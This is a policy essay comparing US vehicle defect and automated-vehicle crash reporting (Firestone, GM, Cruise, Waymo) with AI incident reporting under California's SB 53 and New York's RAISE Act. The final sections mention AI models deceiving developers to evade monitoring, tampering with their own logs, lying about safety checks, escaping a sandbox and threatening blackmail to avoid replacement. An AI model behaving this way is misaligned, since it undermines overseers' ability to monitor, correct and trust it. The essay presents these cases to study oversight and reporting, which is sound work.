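Congress responded to Firestone's unreported claims by telling NHTSA to write an early warning rule by June 30, 2002. The rule would require manufacturers to report data on claims for deaths and serious injuries, totals for property damage, and repair campaigns. The act covers deaths and serious injuries "alleged or proven" to result from a possible defect, so a company cannot withhold a report because it disputes the claim. Congress also allowed NHTSA to demand other information that might help it find defects, and that power is the legal basis for most of the present rule.

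Congress also limited the duty to report. NHTSA cannot require records that a manufacturer does not have, so a company that collects little data has little to report. The agency must not impose undue burdens, considering the manufacturer's costs and its own ability to use the data meaningfully. It may disclose early warning information only if it decides that disclosure will help it carry out the law on defects and recalls.

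NHTSA's failure to follow up on State Farm's warning was harder to fix by law. The act required the agency to explain in its rule how it would review the new reports, and ordered a review of how it decides to open investigations. The Transportation Department had also asked for power to demand reports from insurers, but Congress ordered only a study of whether it would be feasible and useful for insurers to report their claim totals regularly. Congress also raised civil penalties for failing to report and added criminal penalties for some attempts to mislead the agency.

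McDonald thought Congress had acted in haste before an election. He also objected to a proposal by Joan Claybrook of Public Citizen that manufacturers notify NHTSA whenever three lawsuits concerned the same problem. He argued that three complaints might reflect only dissatisfaction, and that manufacturers and their customers would pay for the reporting. His point is weaker for lawsuits, which take more effort than complaints, but any fixed threshold would be arbitrary for products that sell in such different quantities. NHTSA largely avoided choosing a threshold by asking for counts of everything.

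### What an early warning report contains

The early warning rule, in 49 CFR Part 579, applies in full to companies that make or sell at least 5,000 cars, motorcycles, trailers or heavier trucks a year in the United States. The threshold is 500 for emergency vehicles, 100 for buses and 15,000 for each line of tires, and every maker of child seats must file. Smaller companies, and makers of most other equipment, report only claims and notices about deaths. NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), a report to Congress, describes these requirements and the agency's experience with them.

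Suppose a carmaker has sold 200,000 vans with a brake hose that tends to crack after two winters. Between January and March, it receives 40 complaints about weak brakes and pays for 90 repairs under warranty. Dealers send 12 written reports, and the company's engineers write three. One owner claims that her brakes failed and that she broke her wrist in the crash.

The company's report is due by April 30, within 30 days of the end of the quarter. The company submits most of this evidence as counts. For each model and model year, it gives separate totals of complaints, warranty claims, field reports and property damage claims, divided among 25 categories such as steering, air bags, fire and rollover. It also gives the number of vans produced as the exposure count. NHTSA can see that 40 people complained about the brakes and that the company produced 200,000 vans, but not what those people said.

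The company lists the injury claim separately, with the van's identification number, the date and state of the crash, and the part the owner blames. It also sends copies of the three engineers' reports, but it only has to count the dealers' reports. It may withhold documents covered by attorney-client privilege. A field report counts even if the company considers it baseless, and the submission is not an admission that the hose is defective.

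NHTSA then chooses which deaths and injuries to pursue and writes to the manufacturer to request the claim, any police report and data from the vehicle's crash recorder. In 2021 it asked about every fatal incident but only 18 percent of nonfatal injury incidents.

Warnings can be slow because the reports are quarterly, so a complaint received on January 2 may not reach the agency for almost four months. But the system has had some success. *The Number of Tire Age Recommendations Grows*, by the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, describes a recall of 250,000 Bridgestone tires, the second that Bridgestone/Firestone had allegedly made that year because of unfavorable early warning data. By then the company estimated that only 27,000 of the tires were still in use.

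### When a company must give notice of a defect

The other duty begins when a manufacturer learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety. The federal vehicle safety law of 1966 then requires the manufacturer to notify NHTSA and the owners, and to repair the defect. Under 49 CFR Part 573, the notice to NHTSA is due within five working days. Firestone testified that it decided on Tuesday, August 8, 2000, to recall its tires, according to a summary by Rothberg and colleagues. It filed its formal notice on August 16, six working days later and about four years after the claims began to mount.

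Suppose the van maker's engineers open an inquiry into the brake hose on February 3 and the company decides on Monday, September 14, that the hose is a safety defect. Its notice is due on September 21. In the seven months before that decision, NHTSA gets the quarterly counts and a few documents, but no notice that the company is investigating.

The courts have made it harder for carmakers to avoid deciding whether a part is defective. In a 1975 case about truck wheels made by General Motors, a federal appeals court held that a type of part is defective if a significant number fail in ordinary use. The number must be more than trivial but need not be a large share of the parts sold, and the government does not have to identify the engineering cause. What counts as significant depends on how often comparable parts fail and how much the part matters to safety. The ruling is a useful precedent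 for AI because a developer may know how often a model misbehaves long before knowing why.

In a later case about GM's X-cars, a court held that the duties to notify and repair arise when a manufacturer determines, or should have determined, that its vehicles have a safety defect, so a company cannot avoid them by declining to reach a conclusion. But to apply this rule, NHTSA has to find out what the company knew and when, and most of the records are in the company's files.

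In practice, the system depends largely on companies' own decisions. McDonald cites figures from a carmakers' association on more than 7,200 vehicle recalls between 1966 and 1999. Manufacturers conducted nearly all of them voluntarily, and historically about 80 percent without NHTSA's involvement.

| What the manufacturer reports | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning data | End of the quarter | 30 days |
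| Copies of notices and bulletins about defects, sent to dealers or owners | End of the month of issue | 5 working days |
| Safety recall or campaign abroad | Company decides on it, or receives notice of a foreign government's order | 5 working days |
| Safety defect | Company determines that the defect affects safety | 5 working days |

NHTSA's crash reporting order for automated vehicles is separate from all of these.

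### General Motors, Honda and the 2015 audit

Both duties were in force when GM sold millions of cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut down the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM engineers knew by 2004 that some cars stalled in this way, but the company treated stalling as an inconvenience to customers rather than a safety problem. So it made no defect determination, and in its view the five-day deadline had not started.

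GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. The recalls eventually covered 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and the defect has been linked to more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries, according to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts*, a June 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. In May 2014 GM agreed to pay NHTSA $35 million for reporting the defect late, then the largest penalty the agency could impose for such a violation.

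NHTSA also missed the defect. Its staff first considered the failure of GM air bags to deploy as a possible safety issue in 2007, but the agency decided not to investigate, according to Work Truck's *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations*. The reporting categories probably made the defect harder to spot. If a car stalled because of its ignition switch and the air bag then failed in the crash, a company could reasonably count the case under air bags or under the electrical system. An analyst looking for a trend in either category might see nothing unusual.

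From 2003 to 2014, Honda left 1,729 claims of death or injury out of its early warning reports. It attributed the omissions to data entry and programming errors and to an overly narrow reading of the rule. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million, half for those omissions and half for failing to report certain warranty claims and repairs under customer satisfaction campaigns. Honda's explanation is plausible, but if it is true, honest mistakes kept the reports incomplete for 11 years.

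The DOT Office of Inspector General found that NHTSA had the authority to verify that early warning data were complete and accurate but did not do so. It also criticized NHTSA's data analysis, staffing and training. In testimony to the Senate, the inspector general said that the agency concentrated on problems likely to end in recalls, and so did much of its investigating before formally opening a case. That is an understandable way to use a small staff, but it makes the agency more likely to pass over a problem whose cause is still unclear, as it was for the GM air bag failures in 2007.

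The audit made 17 recommendations. In October 2016 the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee was still asking for an assessment of each one's status, according to a letter from the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016). The House committee had reached a similar conclusion about NHTSA in 2000, when the agency had far less data.

### Which reports proved useful

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to study its early warning data. The agency reported in May 2023 that the most effective information included copies of field reports from manufacturers' staff, claims and notices about deaths and injuries, and reports of foreign recalls. Counts of consumer complaints and field reports were the least effective and were a heavy burden on the companies that compiled them.

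The counts fail to identify defects partly because the categories are broad. "Electrical system" covers so many parts that a rise in the total doesn't show which one is responsible. Free preventive repair campaigns can also distort the counts. Manufacturers must report each repair as a warranty claim, so a successful campaign looks like a surge in failures. NHTSA found that these campaigns frequently set off its statistical test for unusual trends and could hide real ones.

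A single report, unlike a total, may describe what broke and what the driver was doing. An analyst who reads that a van's brake pedal sank to the floor on a cold morning can search for similar cases. NHTSA can also add up individual records in any way it likes, but it cannot recover the individual cases if it receives only totals. Similarly, if AI developers sent only totals, recipients could not recover the test records behind them.

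The main ones among NHTSA's 24 proposals would require manufacturers to submit details of each property damage claim and dealer field report instead of counts, and to do so monthly instead of quarterly. Manufacturers would also report the severity of injuries and supply crash recorder data for incidents they had investigated. If they withheld privileged material from a field report, they would have to summarize it. In return, NHTSA would consider asking for the counts of complaints, field reports and property damage claims only when it needed them.

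NHTSA expected the number of incident claims to more than double, partly because it wanted reports on vehicles up to 15 years old instead of 10. Its staff were reviewing and coding every field report by hand, so it planned to receive the reports as structured data that software could sort.

### A list of open safety evaluations

For incidents without a claim of death, injury or property damage, NHTSA estimated that even with these changes it would receive less than 10 percent of the records that might give the first or strongest sign of a defect. It therefore proposed that certain manufacturers send it a list of their internal safety evaluations every two months. These evaluations cover problems that a company is examining to decide whether a safety defect exists or whether to take some other action.

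Appendix D of the report contains a sample form with 21 columns under a few plain questions. For the van's brake hose, the entries might look like this at the end of March:

| Question on the form | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| How is the problem defined? | Cracked front brake hose, with the models and model years affected; no related NHTSA investigation |
| What is the possible effect? | Loss of braking, leading to a crash |
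| When and where did the company learn of it? | January 9, from a dealer |
| Who is affected? | 55 complaints and field reports, one injury, no deaths; about 200,000 vans |
| Why did it happen? | Not yet known |
| What is being done? | Laboratory tests on returned hoses |
| Dates opened and closed | Opened February 3; still open |
| Additional documents | None submitted |

If the company later closed the matter without a recall, it would have to give its reasons. That column may be the most valuable on the form, because Part 573 leaves decisions not to recall unreported. The list would also record when the company first heard of the problem, so NHTSA could more easily judge whether the company had taken too long to make a defect determination.

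The list is arguably a better template for AI developers than either existing duty. When a test suggests that a model sometimes lies about its work, staff may need weeks to rule out flaws in the test. A developer could report the finding as an open question without first deciding that the model is dangerous. The form already allows for an unknown cause and zero injuries.

But a company would report only the evaluations it had formally opened. Employees who expected NHTSA to read the list might discuss a concern informally for longer before opening an evaluation, or call the inquiry something else. The proposal does not define "evaluation", and the agency did not settle which manufacturers would have to file.

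Carmakers' earlier objections to reporting would apply with more force to a list of suspected defects. During the Firestone hearings, some industry leaders favored sharing more information but wanted to protect trade secrets and settlement amounts, as Rothberg and colleagues note. A list of suspected defects would be at least as sensitive, since it would name problems that might turn out to be harmless, and lawyers suing the company would want to see it. McDonald's complaint about the cost of reporting weak evidence would also apply, and the TREAD Act's ban on undue burdens would give manufacturers grounds to challenge a broad rule. But the cost may be modest for a company that already tracks its own investigations.

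NHTSA said in 2023 that it expected to propose its changes as formal rules, but that it might revise or drop some after hearing from the industry and others. There is no sign that it had adopted the list by late 2026, and by then it was easing some requirements. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a survey by the law firm Covington, describes how the agency relaxed new rules on seat belt reminders after manufacturers asked for more flexibility. As of the 2023 report, NHTSA had obtained lists of internal evaluations only through consent orders, which are settlements with individual companies, and only while each order lasted.

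## How crashes of automated vehicles are reported

Early warning reports were a poor way to learn about crashes of automated vehicles. They came only once a quarter and did not show which vehicles had automated systems. A carmaker had to report a death only if someone outside the company had already made a claim or alleged a defect, and companies that only operated automated vehicles generally did not have to file reports. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2026 filing with the White House budget office, the reports also came too late for the agency to identify crashes that needed prompt investigation.

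NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required companies to report individual crashes. Federal law lets the agency demand reports from any person by order, so it did not have to write a new regulation first. But the order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with a copy. In 2026 there were 106 such companies, including carmakers, operators of driverless shuttles and suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028.

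### Which crashes count

The order applies to automated driving systems and to Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed at the same time under a human driver's supervision. NHTSA asks for more reports about automated driving systems because they may have no human driver to correct a mistake.

A crash is any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. The order also applies when the company's vehicle contributes to a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes sharply and the car behind swerves into a wall.

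A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. Without this window, a company could leave a crash unreported if the system handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, the 30 seconds allow for the time a handover takes and for confusion about who is driving.

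| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to the hospital, an air bag deployment, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 calendar days | 5 calendar days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 calendar days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, where the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month | No report |
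| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The last row removes many cases in which someone bumps into a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA had learned little from those reports about how the robotaxi drives.

### When the clock starts

The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash, which the order defines as information from any source, inside or outside the company, in any form and whether or not the company has verified it. A news story, a lawsuit, a customer's phone call and data sent by the vehicle all count. NHTSA lets an unverified allegation start the five days because it wants to hear about crashes while the evidence is fresh.

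A carmaker might learn on Tuesday, June 2, from a local news site that one of its cars hit a cyclist while its driver assistance was allegedly on. Its report is due on Sunday, June 7, because the five-day deadline is not extended for weekends. The carmaker must file even if it doubts the story, but it can leave out what it doesn't know if it explains why. If the cyclist's lawyer writes on June 20 that the cyclist's leg was broken, the carmaker must send an updated report by July 15. New information in any of nine fields can require an update, including the severity of the injuries, whether the system was engaged, and the narrative of the crash.

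A company that reports a crash must pass on new information it receives but need not gather more, according to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's web page about the order. A drug company that reports a serious and unexpected reaction, by contrast, has to investigate it. NHTSA itself investigates the crashes it considers worth the effort, so companies can file quickly, but many of their reports contain little detail.

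NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without personal details. A company may ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, which is usually the most useful part for understanding a crash. NHTSA refuses to keep the rest confidential because, it says, police reports and public crash databases already contain that kind of information.

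A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### From one day to five

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and ten days to update the report. NHTSA replaced this with the current five-day limit. Companies had complained that the one-day limit forced them to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays and made mistakes in the reports more likely. NHTSA conceded that its follow-up often did not begin for several days. It also found that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, without waiting for the formal report.

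The first reason is convincing because a deadline shorter than the agency's own response time is a burden with little benefit, unless the agency uses the early reports to decide what to do that day. The argument from informal contact is weaker because it depends on the goodwill of the companies with the most embarrassing crashes.

NHTSA cut several other reporting requirements at the same time. When two companies know about the same crash, only one now has to report it, unless they have different information. Companies no longer have to update reports at fixed intervals when nothing has changed, or file a monthly statement that they have had no crashes to report. That statement was tedious, but it put the company on record. Without it, a month with no reports may mean that the company had no reportable crashes or that it didn't check for any.

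NHTSA estimates that the changes reduced the total work by 39 percent, from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. For the new figure, it assumes that companies file 9,574 reports and updates a year and spend about two hours on each, half of it an engineer's time and the rest split among two managers and a lawyer. The new total averages about 175 hours for each of the 110 companies that NHTSA expects to be covered in an average year, or roughly a month of one person's work. A few companies file far more reports than the others, so the hours vary widely.

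### What Cruise left out and what Tesla sent late

The best-known failure under the order involved a report that arrived on time. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

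Cruise's one-day report described the collision but left out the dragging, which its staff already knew about. The ten-day update left it out too. Cruise also met with NHTSA officials the day after the crash. A law firm that Cruise later hired to examine its conduct found that staff had intended to let regulators see the dragging on video without mentioning it, and that poor internet connections had disrupted the video in some of the meetings. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

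Cruise had the facts and chose what to include in its report, so a longer deadline would not have helped. Informal contact did not make up for the incomplete report either. NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report the size of its fleet, the distance driven and any traffic violations, none of which the crash order requires from other companies.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit after noticing numerous Tesla reports about crashes that had happened at least several months earlier. Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla being notified of the crash. Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch and the others gradually. It blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

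To decide whether those reports broke the rule, NHTSA has to find out when Tesla received notice of each crash, and the evidence is in Tesla's own systems. The definition of notice includes vehicle reports in any form, so crash data that reached a company server probably counts even if nobody had read it. If the fault kept the data from reaching Tesla, the five-day reporting period may not have started. A company with poorly maintained data systems could then have a better legal excuse for reporting late than one whose systems work.

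### The dispute over renewal

Federal agencies need approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect information of this kind, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks it. OMB gave the crash order a three-year approval in March 2023. When NHTSA asked for comments on a renewal in March 2026, it received 14. Most supported the order but asked for changes.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' association, opposed continuing the order in its current form. It argued that NHTSA, in estimating the work involved, had counted only the reports that companies file. To find those, a company must examine every crash it hears about and keep watching the ambiguous ones in case new facts make them reportable. As a rough guide to the volume, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year about injuries, deaths and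 property damage under the early warning rules from 2018 to 2022. If each one took ten minutes to check, that would add 3,000 hours a year to NHTSA's estimate, and repeated checks would add more. NHTSA did leave this work out, but on these figures including it would not change the general picture.

The alliance also pointed out that the order was growing by itself. Level 2 features were available in a little over a quarter of new vehicles in the 2021 model year and in roughly half by 2025. An order aimed at a new technology will soon cover most new cars, and the alliance thought a duty of that size should go through the normal process for making regulations. It asked NHTSA to:

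- drop Level 2 systems from the order;
- stop requiring reports of minor damage;
- shorten the window from 30 seconds to five, as in a United Nations regulation that the EU applies;
- count the five days as business days.

It also wanted any national system to replace separate state and local reporting.

Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, supported renewing the order but thought it let companies keep too much secret. It wanted crash narratives to be public except where they contained real trade secrets. Its more serious objection was that companies must report only crashes they have notice of, so a company that collects no crash data from its cars may have nothing to report. It cited two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. Ford was already receiving data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it had not designed those programs to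 transmit information about crashes. It learned of the first crash, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later, and of the second, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators called after a month. Consumer Reports proposed that companies able to monitor their vehicles be required to find and report crashes involving them.

The two groups objected to the same definition of notice for opposite reasons. A company has notice of almost any information that reaches it, as the alliance said, but it can usually avoid notice by arranging not to receive the information. A carmaker that installs better crash sensors will therefore file more reports and look worse in the published totals than a competitor that waits for customers to call. NHTSA acknowledges this effect on its web page and warns readers not to treat the reports as a representative sample of crashes.

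The totals also do not show crash rates, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how many miles those vehicles drive. The alliance cited the missing mileage as a reason to doubt the data's value but did not ask NHTSA to collect mileage.

NHTSA rejected nearly all of these proposals in May 2026. It kept the order unchanged and asked OMB for another three years. NHTSA said that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations, and that companies could file early to avoid working on Sundays. It said a shorter window might make new reports hard to compare with old ones, but invited more evidence. It did not want mileage in the reports because it uses them to choose which crashes to investigate, not to rank companies, and it can ask for mileage later. It answered the complaints about notice only by saying that the definition already covers information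 from any source. That does not help when a company has no information, as with Ford and the BlueCruise crashes. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give both sides another chance to make their case.

The agency also declined to require reports of near misses, because reporting them would add to the companies' work. By then it had spent seven months investigating a dangerous behavior that had caused no reported collisions.

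### Waymo and the school buses

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached from a side street as a school bus was letting children off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and continued down the road past the bus's other side. Waymo did not have to report the incident under the crash order because the taxi hit nothing.

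NHTSA learned from the news that a Waymo vehicle had illegally passed a stopped school bus. According to The Robot Report, the Atlanta television station WXIA broadcast a video of the incident. The agency opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), gives "Media Reports" as the reason and lists one incident, with no crashes, injuries or deaths. The agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, because Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week.

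Waymo had been finding the same problem internally, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect notice it eventually filed with NHTSA. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A new release, dated August 20 and in wide use by mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes treated a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the taxi on to get out of the way.

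Waymo's fleet monitoring recorded the first case the company knew of on September 22, the day of the Atlanta incident. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its taxis were passing buses with their stop arms out, and identified the cause. This resembles a propensity finding because the company had measured how often a dangerous behavior occurred and had no victim to report. One difference is that the behavior occurred on public roads, where other people could see it too.

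On October 30 a Waymo safety committee decided to send a software correction without waiting for the next regular release. The company installed it on all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had by then recorded 19 incidents since the start of the school year. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer complained that five of them came after November 5, when Waymo had written to reassure the district about its software updates. Some of those five may have involved taxis that had not yet received the correction.

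The district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road while children were traveling to and from school. On November 24 the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Waymo, asking whether it would comply, whether it had developed a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board considered the matter on December 2, reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall.

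The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the behavior. It filed its notice on December 10, six working days after the board's decision. The notice is due within five working days of the defect determination, but Waymo's chronology has no separate date for that determination. Whether or not the notice was late, NHTSA received it 11 weeks after the first incident known to Waymo and more than three weeks after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Waymo owned every affected vehicle, so it had no customers to warn and nothing left to repair, and the recall served mainly to put the cause and the dates on the public record.

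Defect notification revealed what the crash order had missed, but only after a television report, recordings from a school district's bus cameras and a direct question from NHTSA. Without those cameras, the agency would have had much less to ask about.

NHTSA could demand much more information once it was investigating. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated December 3, the agency asked for every test, simulation and analysis related to the behavior under investigation, including drafts. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which would provide the missing exposure count. For incidents that were not reportable under the crash order, NHTSA asked for video starting at least 30 seconds before each possible traffic violation, since there was no impact to count back from.

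The order can lead to an investigation when a vehicle hits someone. In January 2026 NHTSA opened one into a Waymo taxi that had struck and injured a child near a school. The opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), attributes the investigation to a report filed under the order.

### Whether the correction worked

Waymo taxis kept passing school buses after the recall. By late January the Austin district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026), and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The Atlanta count began about three months before the software release that Waymo blamed, so the release may not explain every case.

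At least one later incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened in Austin on the morning of January 12. An empty Waymo taxi stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it. The November correction had changed how the software weighed blocking a bus against waiting for it, which would not stop a taxi from acting on a person's wrong answer.

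On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and NHTSA will also use it to look for the causes of the later incidents.

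The correction may have partly worked, even given NHTSA's comparison. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction was complete, while the period afterward lasted almost a year, so most of the incidents could have come in the later period even if the number per encounter with a stopped bus fell sharply. A complete remedy, however, would have left almost no incidents in that period.

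Waymo says it has not received a school bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That may reflect a real improvement, but the period includes the summer vacation, and a citation requires a camera or police officer to catch the violation.

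## What AI laws already require developers to report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents within days. None sets such a deadline for reporting dangerous behavior that appears in a test the developer designed to elicit it. Those findings can still reach an authority, but more slowly and largely at the developer's discretion.

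### The expert report behind California's law

Drug and vehicle reporting helped inspire the California law. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics how the state should govern advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "adverse event reporting", a term borrowed from medicine. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the government, and users could report them voluntarily. The report cited existing systems for vaccines, aircraft, vehicle defects and computer security as precedents.

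Their main argument, like Stanford HAI's, was that the government needs to know what happens once people are using a model. They also thought a reporting system could reveal harms nobody had predicted, because regulators wouldn't have to list each one in advance. The proposal concerned models in use and didn't include a duty to report test findings. They discussed testing separately, in chapters on transparency and outside evaluation.

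Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as an attempt to put the experts' advice into law. But the law covers only four types of incident, so it loses much of the benefit of catching harms that nobody predicted. Lawmakers also narrowed it to satisfy opponents, and late amendments limited some of the categories to events that actually cause harm.

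### California's four incidents

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws:

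1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions that the law restricts.

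A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of a few things, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

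The developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law does not define "discovering", so a developer could argue that it has not discovered an incident until it finishes investigating.

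Most items on the list must be reported only if they cause harm. This law does not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt. The sandbox escape by Claude Fable 5.1 hurt nobody, so it could qualify only as deception, and using a hole in a sandbox is not deceptive in itself. The deception category is the only one that resembles a finding about a model's propensities.

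### The evaluation exclusion

The deception category applies only if the model deceives its developer "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so it leaves out most of what developers learn from testing for deception.

Suppose a model doing routine programming for its developer deletes entries from the log of its own actions and tells staff that the log is complete. The developer must report this if the way the model did it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the model does exactly the same thing in a project that staff invented to test whether it would tamper with a log, the developer has no incident to report.

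Whether the exclusion applies depends on the purpose of the test. A test of programming skill is not designed to elicit log tampering, so the exclusion would not apply if the model tampered with a log during one. It probably wouldn't apply to ordinary training either, since training is not an evaluation. Developers may therefore have to report deception they find by accident, even though they don't have to report deception they were testing for.

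Broad audits are harder to classify. Anthropic's automated audit, for example, covers several dozen kinds of behavior at once. If the tested model hides something from its monitors during one session, a lawyer could argue either way about whether Anthropic had designed the session to elicit that behavior. The developer first decides whether the exclusion applies, and if it decides that it does, the state may never learn about the session.

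Lawmakers probably had a sensible reason for the exclusion. Evaluators build situations that tempt a model to misbehave, and a state office would learn little from a report each time a model did. But to explain why advanced AI might be dangerous, the Assembly committee cited two test results that SB 53 would not have required developers to report. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 posed as a person with poor eyesight so that a human worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In the other, Anthropic's Claude 4 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

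Even without the exclusion, the category would not cover every propensity finding, because the model must deceive "the frontier developer" and its behavior must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law does not define a material increase or give a baseline for measuring one. In practice, whether a behavior meets this standard would depend on what else the model can do, since log tampering is more alarming in a model that could carry out a major cyberattack.

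The hypothetical developer whose model lied about its safety checks in 12 of 400 test tasks would have nothing to report, because it designed the test to find such lies and because false statements about routine checks would be hard to link to a catastrophe. If the model told the same lies to real customers, it would be deceiving them rather than its developer, so the developer would have to report the behavior only if it led to one of the other harms on the list.

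### How New York narrowed its trigger

New York's legislature originally passed a broader duty. In the bill reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), developers had to report "safety incidents", which could include events that had harmed nobody. It was enough for an event to give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" and to belong to one of four kinds:

- a model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested;
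- the theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a model.

The bill was still aimed at disasters, since it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. But it did not exclude incidents that occurred during evaluations. If a model tampered with a log in a staged test, its developer would have had to consider whether this was unrequested autonomous behavior or a failure of controls, and whether it was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. If the incident met both tests, the developer would have had 72 hours to report it to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

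This would not have covered every test finding. A developer could have argued that a scripted test is not an "incident", or that the test was too artificial to be evidence of anything. The 12 false statements would have been hard to fit into the definition unless the skipped checks protected something like a chemical plant. Still, the bill used roughly the right criterion for judging a test result, which is whether it shows that the model is more dangerous than people had thought.

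Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still* (2025) reports that her proposal gave companies 15 days to report an incident and required a report only if the incident had definitely happened. Legislators negotiated the return of the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened.

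New York's amending law did not restore the original trigger for reporting. The law, which LegiPlex (2026) lists as enacted on March 27, 2026, repealed and replaced the original article. Its text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the exclusion for evaluations. When the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, developers will have to report sooner in New York than in California, but only about the same few events. The amending law also dropped a requirement to record safety tests and their results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

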